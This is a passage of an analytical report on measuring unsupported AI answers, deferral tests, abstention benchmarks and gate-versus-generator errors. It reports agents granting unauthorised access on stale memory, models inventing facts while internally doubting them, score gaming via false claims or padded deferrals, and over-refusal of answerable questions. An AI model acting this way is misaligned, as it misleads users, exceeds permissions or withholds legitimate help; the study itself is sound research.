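When the reader is a program, a log can record every action it takes, and one unlicensed claim can lead to several actions. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studies agents that use memory products, which condense past conversations into short "facts" for later use. In four invented sessions, a user mentions that a colleague, Alice, has been promoted to admin. Alice is later demoted to viewer, with fewer permissions, but the memory never receives the correction. It still contains a confident statement that Alice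 is an admin, with no sign that this is out of date.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then handled four access requests per session. It granted unauthorised access on 11 of the 16 requests (0.69) with the memory product mem0, and on 12 of the 16 (0.75) with another, LangMem. In sessions where the user did mention that Alice had lost her status, both products updated the record and the agent granted no unauthorised access.

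These rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in real companies, because Kwon wrote the requests and the rates depend heavily on how many of them went beyond Alice's real permissions. The experiment does show that the basic formula fails to count multiple actions from a single claim. With mem0, four stale claims led to 11 unauthorised grants, an average of 2.75 each. For programs, the "share acted on" should therefore become the average number of actions per unlicensed claim.

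The wording of the stored claim affected the agents more than its source did. In a separate test with five models, the two Claude models granted no unauthorised access when the stored claim was that Alice was "probably" an admin, while the other three granted it on 24% to 40% of requests. With "reportedly", four of the five models granted access as often as when the claim had no hedge. Dropping "probably" from a memory can therefore turn a licensed, hedged claim into an unlicensed one and make an agent more likely to act on it.

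Agents told to distrust the memory stopped making unauthorised grants, but only because they under-relied on it completely, passing every request to a person even when the memory was correct. In another test, Kwon also gave three of the models a staff directory to check, and they made the right decision every time. The directory was always accurate, so the test doesn't show what would happen if it were out of date too.

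### Counting court filings

Court filings are the most visible record of people acting on invented claims, because a judge may describe the error in a public decision. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in France, has collected these decisions since 2025. His database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

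This count can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, or how many invented citations they caught before filing. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but some concern other AI-generated arguments. The count is also incomplete, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives several reasons. Judges and opponents probably fail to spot many fabrications, judges don't mention all the ones they do spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find online.

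The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which in the formula would mean fewer unlicensed answers. The count could also have fallen because lawyers checked more citations and so acted on a smaller share of those answers, or because judges stopped remarking on a familiar problem. The use of AI has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use has grown among everyone who files, the rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen faster than the count, but a survey of summer associates is weak evidence about people who can't afford a lawyer.

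### Other grounds and blame

A person who acts after reading an unlicensed answer may not be acting because of it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotes and fined him $1,000, but still granted part of his motion. Filing the quotes was an unwarranted action. The part of the motion he won presumably rested on other grounds, so an auditor would be wrong to count successful motions as harm from the chatbot.

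An operator can estimate the effect of an answer by comparing users who received it with similar users who didn't. Suppose that 50% of employees who read an unsupported deadline file late, but so do 30% of employees who never asked. The answer accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points, so the 48 unlicensed answers cause about 10 late claims instead of 24. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Giving false deadlines to randomly chosen users would make the groups alike, but it would be unethical. An operator could instead test a new gate or a clearer warning on a random half of its users and compare what the two halves do.

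Critics also worry that this measure shifts blame to users. If an operator counts only the bad answers that people act on, it can treat each one as the user's failure to check, and improve its figures by adding a disclaimer instead of fixing the system. Users have a reasonable defence, since the evidence shows that general warnings hardly change what people do and that people miss many errors even when they are looking at the result.

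Courts and tribunals have held both the companies that deploy chatbots and the people who use them responsible for errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Courts have also punished lawyers for filing invented citations, because checking authorities is part of a lawyer's job. A customer asking about a fare has no such duty and often no practical way to check the answer.

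Supporters of counting actions can meet much of this criticism by publishing both parts of the formula, the number of unlicensed answers and the share that users act on. If an operator reports only the total, say 24 unwarranted actions per 1,000 questions, readers can't tell whether it released 24 unlicensed answers that users always acted on or 240 that users mostly caught. In the second case, the total is low only because users were careful, and it would rise if they became less so.

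## When deferring is the right response

An operator can reduce the number of unwarranted answers that reach users by having the system defer more often, but it needs a way to tell which deferrals were right. People who count false statements would consider a deferral right if the withheld answer was wrong. People who count unsupported claims would consider it right if the evidence was insufficient, and people who score the decision would consider it right if answering would, on average, have led to worse results than deferring.

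### One question, three verdicts

Suppose an employee asks the expenses assistant whether she can claim for a taxi home after working late. The only policy it finds covers taxis to airports and stations. The generator drafts "Yes, if you left after 9 pm", a common rule at other companies. The gate blocks the draft, and the assistant tells her that the policy doesn't mention late work. The company does have a 9 pm rule, but it is in a staff handbook that the assistant can't search. In past checks, drafts of this kind were right about 80% of the time.

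The deferral was a mistake under the wrong-answer test, because the draft was right. It was correct under the evidence test, because nothing the assistant found mentioned late work. The result of the cost test depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 3, the threshold for answering is 75%, so the assistant should have answered. If the employee is about to book taxis for a team of twenty and the penalty is 9, the threshold is 90%, so the assistant was right to defer.

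If the company had changed the rule to 10 pm the day before, the deferral would have passed the wrong-answer test, even though the assistant had the same evidence and the same draft. The test is therefore a poor guide to what a system should do in a single case, but over many cases it shows how many errors the deferrals prevented. The evidence test would require a deferral even if such drafts were right 99% of the time. The cost test avoids both problems, but it requires a probability and a measure of harm, which operators often have to guess.

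### Labelling low evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for systems that retrieve documents. The retrieved text, or context, is sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

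A labeller can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so a system can use it while running. But the definition doesn't test whether the text is true. The outdated 90-day travel policy would count as sufficient evidence for the 12 June deadline, so outdated evidence needs its own label.

Researchers often create test cases with weak evidence instead of looking for existing ones. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to edit answerable questions and their source passages, introducing six kinds of flaw at three strengths each. At the lowest strength, a competent model should still be able to answer.

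| State of the evidence | Example for the expenses assistant | How researchers label or create it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No policy mentions late-night taxis | *AbstentionBench* deletes the facts that a maths or science problem depends on |
| Partial | A policy says who can claim but not how much | Joren and colleagues label the whole context insufficient |
| Stale | Finance replaced the policy in February | *AbstentionBench* treats a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the models' latest training cut-off |
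| Conflicting | Two current policies give different deadlines | Muhamed and colleagues edit a passage so that it gives two figures for the same fact |

The label for stale evidence suits a model that answers from memory better than an assistant that retrieves documents. Graders' instructions can also be out of date about how systems work. The rubric in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a model credit on time-sensitive questions for saying it has no access to real-time updates. An assistant with live search could earn that credit by falsely claiming to have no such access.

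Labels for whether a context is sufficient to answer a question are fairly reliable on carefully chosen examples. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. In RefusalBench, a human expert checked 180 edited items from each of two test sets and approved 93.1% in one and 88.3% in the other.

For those items, Muhamed and colleagues kept only the edits that every checking model approved. Before this filter, the models often disagreed. On one test set they approved 91.0% of their own edits on average, but only 82.1% of edits by other models. For one pair of models, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was as low as 0.061. Kappa can be low even when labellers usually agree, if nearly every item gets the same label. Even so, requiring unanimity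 will remove many of the borderline cases that a deployed system meets. *EARS* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, also warns that artificially altered questions may not reflect what real users ask.

### Right answers from insufficient evidence

The wrong-answer test and the evidence test often disagree. In the experiments by Joren and colleagues, leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions that had insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model remembered the answer from training or used its own knowledge to fill a gap between two passages. If a system had deferred on 100 such questions, the wrong-answer test would count 35 to 62 of the deferrals as mistakes, while the evidence test would count none.

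Joren and colleagues therefore advise against deferring every time the context is insufficient. They trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the generator's own confidence rating, and had the system defer when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Basing the decision on the chance of an error is also closer to the cost test.

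A confidence score alone may miss questions that have no good answer, such as those with a false premise. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The models' confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but it barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. On real questions from Reddit, half of which contained a false assumption, confidence detected the false assumptions little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58). Classifiers that read the models' internal activations did moderately well (0.69 to 0.78). Telling a model to check the premise didn't work, because the model also challenged sound questions, with a false-challenge rate of 57%.

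Wagner proposes setting separate limits for answering unanswerable questions and for answering other questions wrongly. With limits of 15% and 50% respectively, a system with a separate threshold for each kind of error met both limits on an 8-billion-parameter model while releasing 75% of the model's right answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The 50% limit is very loose and these are small models, but the gap suggests that an operator would lose fewer right answers by checking separately whether a question has an answer and whether the model's answer is right.

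Training a model on the wrong-answer test alone may also damage its judgement of evidence. *GRACE* (2026), which trains models to cite retrieved evidence and to abstain, finds that rewarding only the final outcome can distort how a model judges whether it has enough evidence.

### What abstention benchmarks give credit for

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions are underspecified, subjective or out of date, have false premises, or have no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average. These models often invented a missing fact and gave a definite answer, even when their reasoning included doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models detect internally that a problem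 can't be solved but don't include this in their answers.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and the effect may depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention* reports that models abstained better on underspecified tasks after training that rewarded efficient reasoning.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a smaller version of AbstentionBench with 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of which are unanswerable. A model that always deferred would have perfect recall, but only 44.7% of its deferrals would be appropriate. Each prompt also includes a cue indicating one of four reward levels for deferring, so an evaluator can check whether the model defers more often when the reward is higher.

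Benchmarks also differ on what counts as abstaining, so an abstention score is hard to interpret without the grader's instructions. AbstentionBench counts answers that express uncertainty or caveats, and the grader's instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also allow answers with sufficient caveats. "I'm not certain, but you can probably claim for the taxi" might therefore score as a deferral, even though the employee may well submit the claim. RefusalBench is stricter because a model must also name the flaw in the evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model with one source document, did this in 73.0% of the cases that called for it, but in only 36.1% with several documents, where the best result was DeepSeek-R1's 47.4%.

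### Scoring each part of a question

A single label is especially crude when a user asks several things at once. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether her degree qualifies, what English score she needs and whether her average grade is high enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the first two points. Mohammadi's pilot labels each part separately.

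| Does the material cover this part? | What the response does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answers from the material only | Correct answer |
| Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim | Answer plus claim |
| Yes | Doesn't answer | Unnecessary withholding |
| No | Makes no claim | Correct withholding |
| No | Makes a claim | Unsupported claim |
| Either | Declines on safety or policy grounds | Refusal |

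A claim still counts when it is hedged. For example, "I don't know, but it usually depends on your university" is an unsupported claim on an uncovered part, though a grader following AbstentionBench might call it an abstention. An added claim counts against the response even if it is true. So does stating something more strongly than the material does, such as by changing "may" to "will". Advice about what to do next is acceptable unless it states a fact. The pilot also accepts silence as correct withholding, which is a weakness because the student may not notice that the assistant skipped her third question.

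Mohammadi wrote five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools. Each has a three-part question and six sets of reference material, and each set covers one, two or all three parts. In 25 of the 30 resulting cases, the material covers only part of the question. If each case were labelled only as sufficient or insufficient, a system that deferred on all 25 would be marked correct every time, even though it withheld answers to 35 of the 50 parts that the material covered.

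Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times under a default prompt and five times with an added instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. This gave 150 responses and 450 parts for each combination of model and prompt. Two models judged the same responses.

| Model and prompt | Unsupported claims on uncovered parts (Haiku 4.5 / Sonnet 5.5 as judge) | Added claims on covered parts (Haiku 4.5 / Sonnet 5.5 as judge) |
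|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 71% / 85% | 25% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 90% / 93% | 26% / 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to use only the material | 0% / 2% | 2% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to use only the material | 6% / 9% | 8% / 19% |

The instruction removed nearly all the unsupported claims about parts the material didn't cover. Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For example, the material said that "many job sites prohibit bots", and a model answered the user's question with an unqualified "No".

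Counting refusals separately from correct withholding clearly raised Llama's measured rate of unsupported claims. Under the default prompt, with Haiku as judge, Llama refused 22 of the 200 uncovered parts and made unsupported claims on 161 of the other 178, a rate of 90%. Counting the refusals as correct withholding would have lowered the rate to about 81% (161 of 200) and made Llama seem better at recognising the limits of its material than it was.

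The results also depended on which model was the judge. Under the default prompt, the share of parts given the right verdict was 10 percentage points higher for Haiku than for Llama with the Haiku judge, but there was no clear difference with the Sonnet judge. Mohammadi also labelled three samples of 30 parts by hand. In the last sample, his labels matched the Haiku judge's on 20 parts (kappa 0.52) and the Sonnet judge's on 22 (kappa 0.61). Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer had added something to the material.

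This is a small study. One person wrote the cases, the reference material, the rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from Anthropic. The large effect of the instruction is convincing because it appears with both models and both judges, but the rates of added claims are much less certain.

### Deferrals that tell the reader nothing

A system can defer at the right time and still leave the user no better off. "This requires further review" gives the employee with the taxi claim nothing to do next. She would learn from a useful deferral that the travel policy covers only airport and station taxis, and that the staff handbook might cover late work.

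de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, measure this difference in synthetic banking cases. They score each deferral from 0 to 1 on specificity (whether it names details of the case), explanation (whether it says why they prevent a decision) and resolution, which they call "boundary shift" (whether it says what would settle the case). The *cosmetic deadlock rate* is the share of deferrals with too little content:

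CDL = deferrals with specificity or explanation below 0.3 / all deferrals.

*Deferral information utilisation* (DIU) is the average, over all deferrals, of

(specificity × explanation × resolution)^(1/3).

If any of the three scores is zero, the deferral contributes nothing to the DIU. According to one real deferral, the case required "further review due to the complexity of the situation". The deferral scored 0.25 for specificity, 0.45 for explanation and 0.20 for resolution, so it counted as empty and contributed about 0.28 to the DIU.

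The study compared two systems built on Llama 3.1 70B. In one, the model interpreted a written policy itself. The other added controls outside the model, including fixed rules for clear cases, such as a rule to defer when a file was less than 15% complete. On 300 cases, the added controls reduced the CDL from 0.273 to 0.074 and raised the DIU from 0.298 to 0.766.

These gains don't show that the model wrote better deferrals. Rule-made deferrals always get perfect scores because their templates cite the threshold and the missing information. The deferrals that the model wrote in the second system had a CDL of about 0.41, no better than in the first. The difference in overall CDL was also not statistically significant (p = 0.162), because the first system seldom deferred. The first system's bootstrap standard deviation of 0.14 would be consistent with about ten deferrals, so the 27% might mean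 three out of eleven.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If the model-written deferrals had a CDL of 0.41 and the rule-made ones a CDL of zero, rules must have made about 82% of the deferrals to bring the overall CDL down to 0.074. The perfect DIU scores of the rule-made deferrals would then put the overall DIU at 0.82 or higher, but the published value is 0.766. The overall CDL and DIU may cover different sets of deferrals.

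The scores come from a checklist that rewards length and words such as "specifically" and "therefore", so a system could raise its scores by padding its deferrals. A better test would give each deferral to a reviewer and record whether she could find the missing information.

A clear deferral can also be wrong, or at least be scored as wrong. When de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González removed information from the files, the second system's DIU rose to 0.852 while its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 38.8%. They had set the correct decisions before removing the information. If approval was correct for the complete file, a system that deferred because half the file was missing would be marked wrong, even though its deferral would pass the evidence test. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the choice of test.

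### When a display passes for evidence

A system cannot resolve some questions by retrieving more documents. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

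A second experiment, on cryptocurrency prices, tested whether it mattered that the numbers were real. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the full panel with figures from another date, they still answered 36.8% of the time. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase, while four other models never answered and three nearly always did.

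The three tests give very different results in these cases. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, about half of all deferrals would withhold a correct prediction, and that half would count as mistakes under the wrong-answer test. Every deferral would be appropriate under the evidence test, and under the cost test deferrals would be appropriate whenever a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains.

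Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment, even one that gave a probability of 50%. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, so most of the commitments were cautious. Even so, the commitments had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 for answering 50% every time.

When told to classify the question before answering, the models correctly called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel of indicators. Across the bare question and the full panel, they answered only 0.4% of the questions they had classified as unpredictable. They also answered nearly all of a matched set of questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a given number.

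Aggarwal then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model answered none of the original 40 share-price questions, with or without the panel, and still answered all the matched questions that the data could settle. Because there were only 40 share-price questions, its true rate of answering such questions could be as high as about 9%.

The trained behavior held up poorly when the prompt format changed. When the model had to give only a decision and a probability, with no room for reasoning, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% across training runs to 46–78%. In most runs, the model still rarely answered the unpredictable questions, but it often searched the web for information that couldn't exist yet. In one run, the model was trained on a slightly smaller set of 516 cases and answered all 48 unpredictable questions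 about cryptocurrency and weather, giving a probability each time. The formats were not always tested on the same questions, so the format may not explain the whole change, but an operator that changes the output format should still measure deferral again.

### The case against deferring often

A model that defers often can leave many answerable questions unanswered. In RefusalBench, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

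A user who gets a deferral still needs an answer, and she may turn to a worse source. The simplest version of the cost test gives a deferral zero points, which assumes she stops looking. Suppose she asks a colleague who is right with probability *q*, while the withheld draft was right with probability *p*. If a right answer from either scores one point and a wrong one loses *L*, deferring scores *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and answering is better whenever *p* is greater than *q*, however large *L* is. If the taxi draft is 80% likely to be right and the colleague only 70%, deferring raises the employee's chance of getting a wrong answer from 20% to 30%.

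How often this happens depends on where users go, and there is little evidence on that. In the medical study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people who relied on their usual resources did as well as those who used a leading model, so other sources aren't necessarily worse.

Supporters of deferral can also reply that an unsupported answer may stop a user from looking further, and that a good deferral can direct her to a better source. If the assistant sends the employee to the staff handbook, *q* may be close to 1, but a vague deferral leaves her to guess whom to ask.

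One can also argue that a system doesn't have to defer often to avoid unsupported claims. Aggarwal's 12 models declined none of the 864 answerable questions, and Mohammadi's instruction removed most unsupported claims while leaving few covered parts unanswered. A system can also answer the parts of a question that its evidence settles and defer on the rest. This argument is strong for questions with clear boundaries, like those in both experiments, but weaker for ordinary requests, where labellers may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

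### What would settle the choice of test

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment on what happens after a deferral. An operator could choose low-stakes questions that the model lacks the evidence to answer, such as those about small taxi claims that finance checks before paying. Users would be randomly shown either the model's draft answer, marked as unconfirmed, or a specific deferral. Researchers would record where users went next, how long they took and whether they ended up with the right answer. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% of users reaching the right answer would take about 290 users in each group.

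If users who saw the drafts did better, the evidence test would be too strict for such questions, and the operator should instead estimate the harms of answering and of deferring. If they did worse because they stopped checking, the case for deferring whenever the evidence is insufficient would be stronger. The operator would also have to compare deferral messages of different quality, since a vague one could make any deferral policy look bad.

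In a second study, several people should independently label whether each of a set of real questions has sufficient evidence. If they often disagree, the evidence test can't reliably distinguish systems with similar scores, even if it is sensible in principle. Researchers could also score the same systems by all three tests. If the ranking stayed the same, the choice of test would matter little to a buyer comparing those systems.

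These studies wouldn't settle every case. An operator might reasonably keep the evidence test for claims that fall under Jülich's certificate rule, such as an accusation against a politician, even if dropping the test would give users more right answers.

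## Whether an error belongs to the generator or the gate

An operator will find some answers that its system should have withheld, whichever test for deferral it uses. The generator wrote those answers and the gate released them, so engineers can reasonably disagree about which to fix.

One argument for fixing the generator is that a gate can stop a bad draft, but only the generator can write a good one from the same evidence. Gates also block some sound drafts by mistake. And if the gate fails, or an engineer turns it off to reduce delays, users receive everything the generator writes.

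Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, argues for fixing the gate. A language model needs to write both from the evidence it has been given and from patterns it learned in training. Hintsanen argues that the failure occurs when the system releases a guess as if the evidence supported it. On this view, a bad draft is harmless until somebody receives it, so the operator should block it before release instead of correcting it afterwards. Starting with the gate is also practical, because a company that rents its generator from another firm may be unable to retrain it but can still change its own release rule.

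Both arguments apply to nearly every unlicensed answer that reaches a user, because either a sound draft or a working gate would have prevented it. A few errors belong to neither the generator nor the gate, such as the 12 June deadline, which came from an outdated policy in the document store. For the rest, it is more useful to ask which change would prevent the most unlicensed answers without withholding too many good ones. An operator can't work that out from released answers alone.

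### Two assistants with the same results

Take the assistant that received 1,000 questions, and call it A. Assistant B receives the same questions, but its generator never defers.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferrals by the generator | 80 | 0 |
| Supported drafts | 760, of which 38 blocked | 760, of which 38 blocked |
| Unsupported drafts, evidence settles the question | 40, of which 28 blocked | 40, of which 28 blocked |
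| Unsupported drafts, low evidence | 120, of which 84 blocked | 200, of which 164 blocked |
| Supported answers released | 722 | 722 |
| Unsupported answers released | 48 | 48 |
| All deferrals | 230 | 230 |
| Escape rate | 48 / 160 = 30% | 48 / 240 = 20% |

If the two assistants word their deferrals alike, an outsider who perfectly labels every released answer and every deferral will get the same unlicensed-release rate, coverage and over-deferral rate for both. She can't discover that B's generator writes 50% more unsupported drafts than A's, or that B's gate stops more of them. The number of unlicensed answers is the number of unlicensed drafts multiplied by the escape rate, and many combinations of the two give 48.

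### Swapping the gates

An engineer with both systems could swap their gates. The result can be predicted by assuming that each gate blocks the same share of each kind of draft as before. B's gate releases 12 of 40 unsupported drafts where the evidence settles the question, and 18% of those with low evidence. With A's generator, it would release 12 plus 18% of 120 low-evidence drafts, or about 34 unlicensed answers. With B's generator, A's gate would release 12 plus 30% of 200 low-evidence drafts, or 72 unlicensed answers.

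| Unlicensed answers released | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 48 | 34 |
| Generator B | 72 | 48 |

All four pairs release the same 722 supported answers, so the best choice is A's generator with B's gate. But the number of errors due to B's generator depends on the gate it is paired with. Replacing B's generator with A's would prevent 24 unlicensed answers with A's gate but only about 14 with B's, because B's stricter gate already blocks more of the extra bad drafts that B's generator produces.

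The prediction also depends on a doubtful assumption. A's generator may defer on the 80 questions where the lack of evidence is easiest to see. If both gates would block every draft on those questions, then B's gate caught those 80 easy cases and 84 of the other 120, as A's gate did. The two gates would be equally good, and all four pairs would release 36 unlicensed answers. B's escape rate would be lower only because its generator sent the gate many drafts that were easy to catch.

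An escape rate therefore describes a gate together with a particular generator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by letting the chance of a false acceptance vary from case to case. A gate can be excellent at catching randomly chosen errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make, so the paper recommends measuring the gate on that generator's real errors rather than synthetic ones.

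Experiments also found that stronger generators can make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers, models that judge whether an answer is right. As the generators became stronger, the verifiers rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, and strong ones did so less. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's work. All three found errors most easily in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

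The size of this effect could determine whether the swap is worthwhile for the engineer. If B's gate caught only 70% of the low-evidence drafts from A's generator, instead of 82%, the new pair would release 48 unlicensed answers and she would gain nothing.

### Withheld answers as missing data

An outsider can't swap components, but she might try to estimate what a system withheld. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, studied this problem for classifiers, programs that assign an input such as an image to a category. They treat each withheld prediction as a missing entry in a data set. Their *counterfactual score* is the average score the classifier would have had if it had never been allowed to withhold:

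counterfactual score = share answered × score on answered inputs + share withheld × score on withheld inputs.

An outsider can measure everything except the score on withheld inputs. For both assistants, 94% of released answers are supported. With the gates off, A's figure would fall to 83% (760 of 920 drafts) and B's to 76% (760 of 1,000).

Choe and colleagues simulated a similar pair of classifiers. One was right on 86% of the inputs it answered, and the other on 81%. If they had answered everything, they would have scored 86% and 74%. The weaker one answered 62% of inputs, so only about 63% of the answers it withheld must have been right.

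They prove that an evaluator can estimate the counterfactual score under two conditions:

- **Missing at random:** once the evaluator knows the input, the decision to withhold tells her nothing more about whether the prediction would have been right. A classifier meets this condition on fresh test data because it can't see the correct labels when it decides.
- **Positivity:** every kind of input has at least some small chance of getting an answer.

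Suppose a system receives 100 similar questions about overseas travel and answers 20 of them, chosen at random. If 15 of the 20 answers are supported, an evaluator can count each answer five times and estimate that 75 of the 100 drafts were supported. Choe and colleagues combine this kind of weighting with a model that predicts the score from the input. In their simulations, the combination gave narrower error margins than weighting alone.

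A fixed rule that always blocks certain drafts breaks the second condition. If the gate blocks every answer about overseas travel, the evaluator has no answered travel questions to represent the blocked ones, and the generator could be right on all of them or none. More data from the same system doesn't help. Choe and colleagues once got the correct result for two image classifiers with fixed thresholds, but they attribute it to chance similarities between the images on which the two withheld predictions and between their scores on those images.

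Language models can also break the proof's first condition, that the classifier always makes the same prediction for the same input. Given the same question twice, a language model may draft "13 May" the first time and "12 June" the second, and a gate that reads the drafts may release the first and block the second. The released answers then look better than the blocked ones even for identical questions. Weighting by question can't correct this, so the evaluator would need the drafts themselves.

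An outsider also has to decide whether to reward a system for making good predictions or for withholding bad ones. Choe and colleagues contrast their counterfactual score, which also counts the withheld predictions, with an older withholding score, which gives credit for each right prediction the system releases and each wrong one it withholds. In their example, two classifiers answer 50 easy inputs correctly and withhold their predictions on 40 of 50 hard ones. On the hard inputs, one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The first has the higher counterfactual score, 90% against 80%, but the lower withholding score, 66% against 72%, because more of the predictions it withheld were right. A hospital that might have to use withheld predictions in an emergency would prefer the first classifier, while an engineer checking whether the system withholds the right cases would care more about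 the withholding score.

### What logs give the operator

An operator that stores every draft can grade a random sample of released drafts and another of blocked drafts, instead of relying on estimates made from outside. The grades show roughly how many unlicensed drafts the generator writes and what share of them the gate releases. The samples should be separate because blocked drafts are less common, and a single sample might contain too few. If the system sends failed drafts back for repair, the log should keep each version. Otherwise a generator that needed three attempts will look as good as one that succeeded on its first.

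The operator can find out what a different gate would do with the same drafts by running it on the saved text, since the logs alone don't show this. Buyers, regulators and users usually can't read the logs or run that test. They see the released answers and the deferrals, and depend on the operator's word for the rest.

Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to show evaluators the prediction in a small, agreed share of the cases where a system withholds it. They worry that a vendor can use withholding to limit its liability. They say a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash, making its safety record look better.

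The agreed share would have to be large enough to give the auditor a useful sample. If assistant A's vendor revealed 5% of its blocked drafts, she would get seven or eight drafts from 1,000 questions. From 20,000 questions she would get 150, enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, what share of the blocked drafts were sound.

### Instructing the generator or adding a gate

Hintsanen tested both remedies on the same 50 questions, ten in each of five conditions: the context contained the answer, the context was empty or lacked the answer, two sources conflicted, retrieval had returned related text without the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident answer that no evidence supported. A correct system would answer the first ten questions and defer on the other 40.

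Each model ran in four set-ups. One had no protection. In another, an instruction told the model to defer when the evidence was insufficient. A third kept the original prompt but added a gate, and the last used both. The gate calculated a *support deficit* from three scores between 0 and 1:

support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + overlap) / 3.

Agreement is the share of three sampled answers that match the most common one. Stability measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and overlap is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the context. The gate blocked any answer with a deficit above 0.55.

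The table shows the share of the 50 questions on which Hintsanen recorded a hallucination. Nearly all of these hallucinations were answers given when the system should have deferred.

| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Gate alone | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction alone | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The gate alone never blocked an answerable question. It worked well when the model was under pressure to answer, reducing GPT-4o-mini's failures from five in ten to one in ten. Its main weakness was conflicting evidence. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each got an unsupported answer past it on seven of the ten questions with conflicting sources. The models chose one source and repeated its answer, so the answer scored well on agreement and stability. It also had some overlap with the context because its words appeared there.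 The lowest scores that Hintsanen gives for these cases are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. An answer with all three would have a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit.

The instruction handled the conflicts but made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o defer on one of the ten questions they could have answered. Adding the gate did not fix that mistake, because the combined system deferred whenever either the instruction or the gate triggered a deferral.

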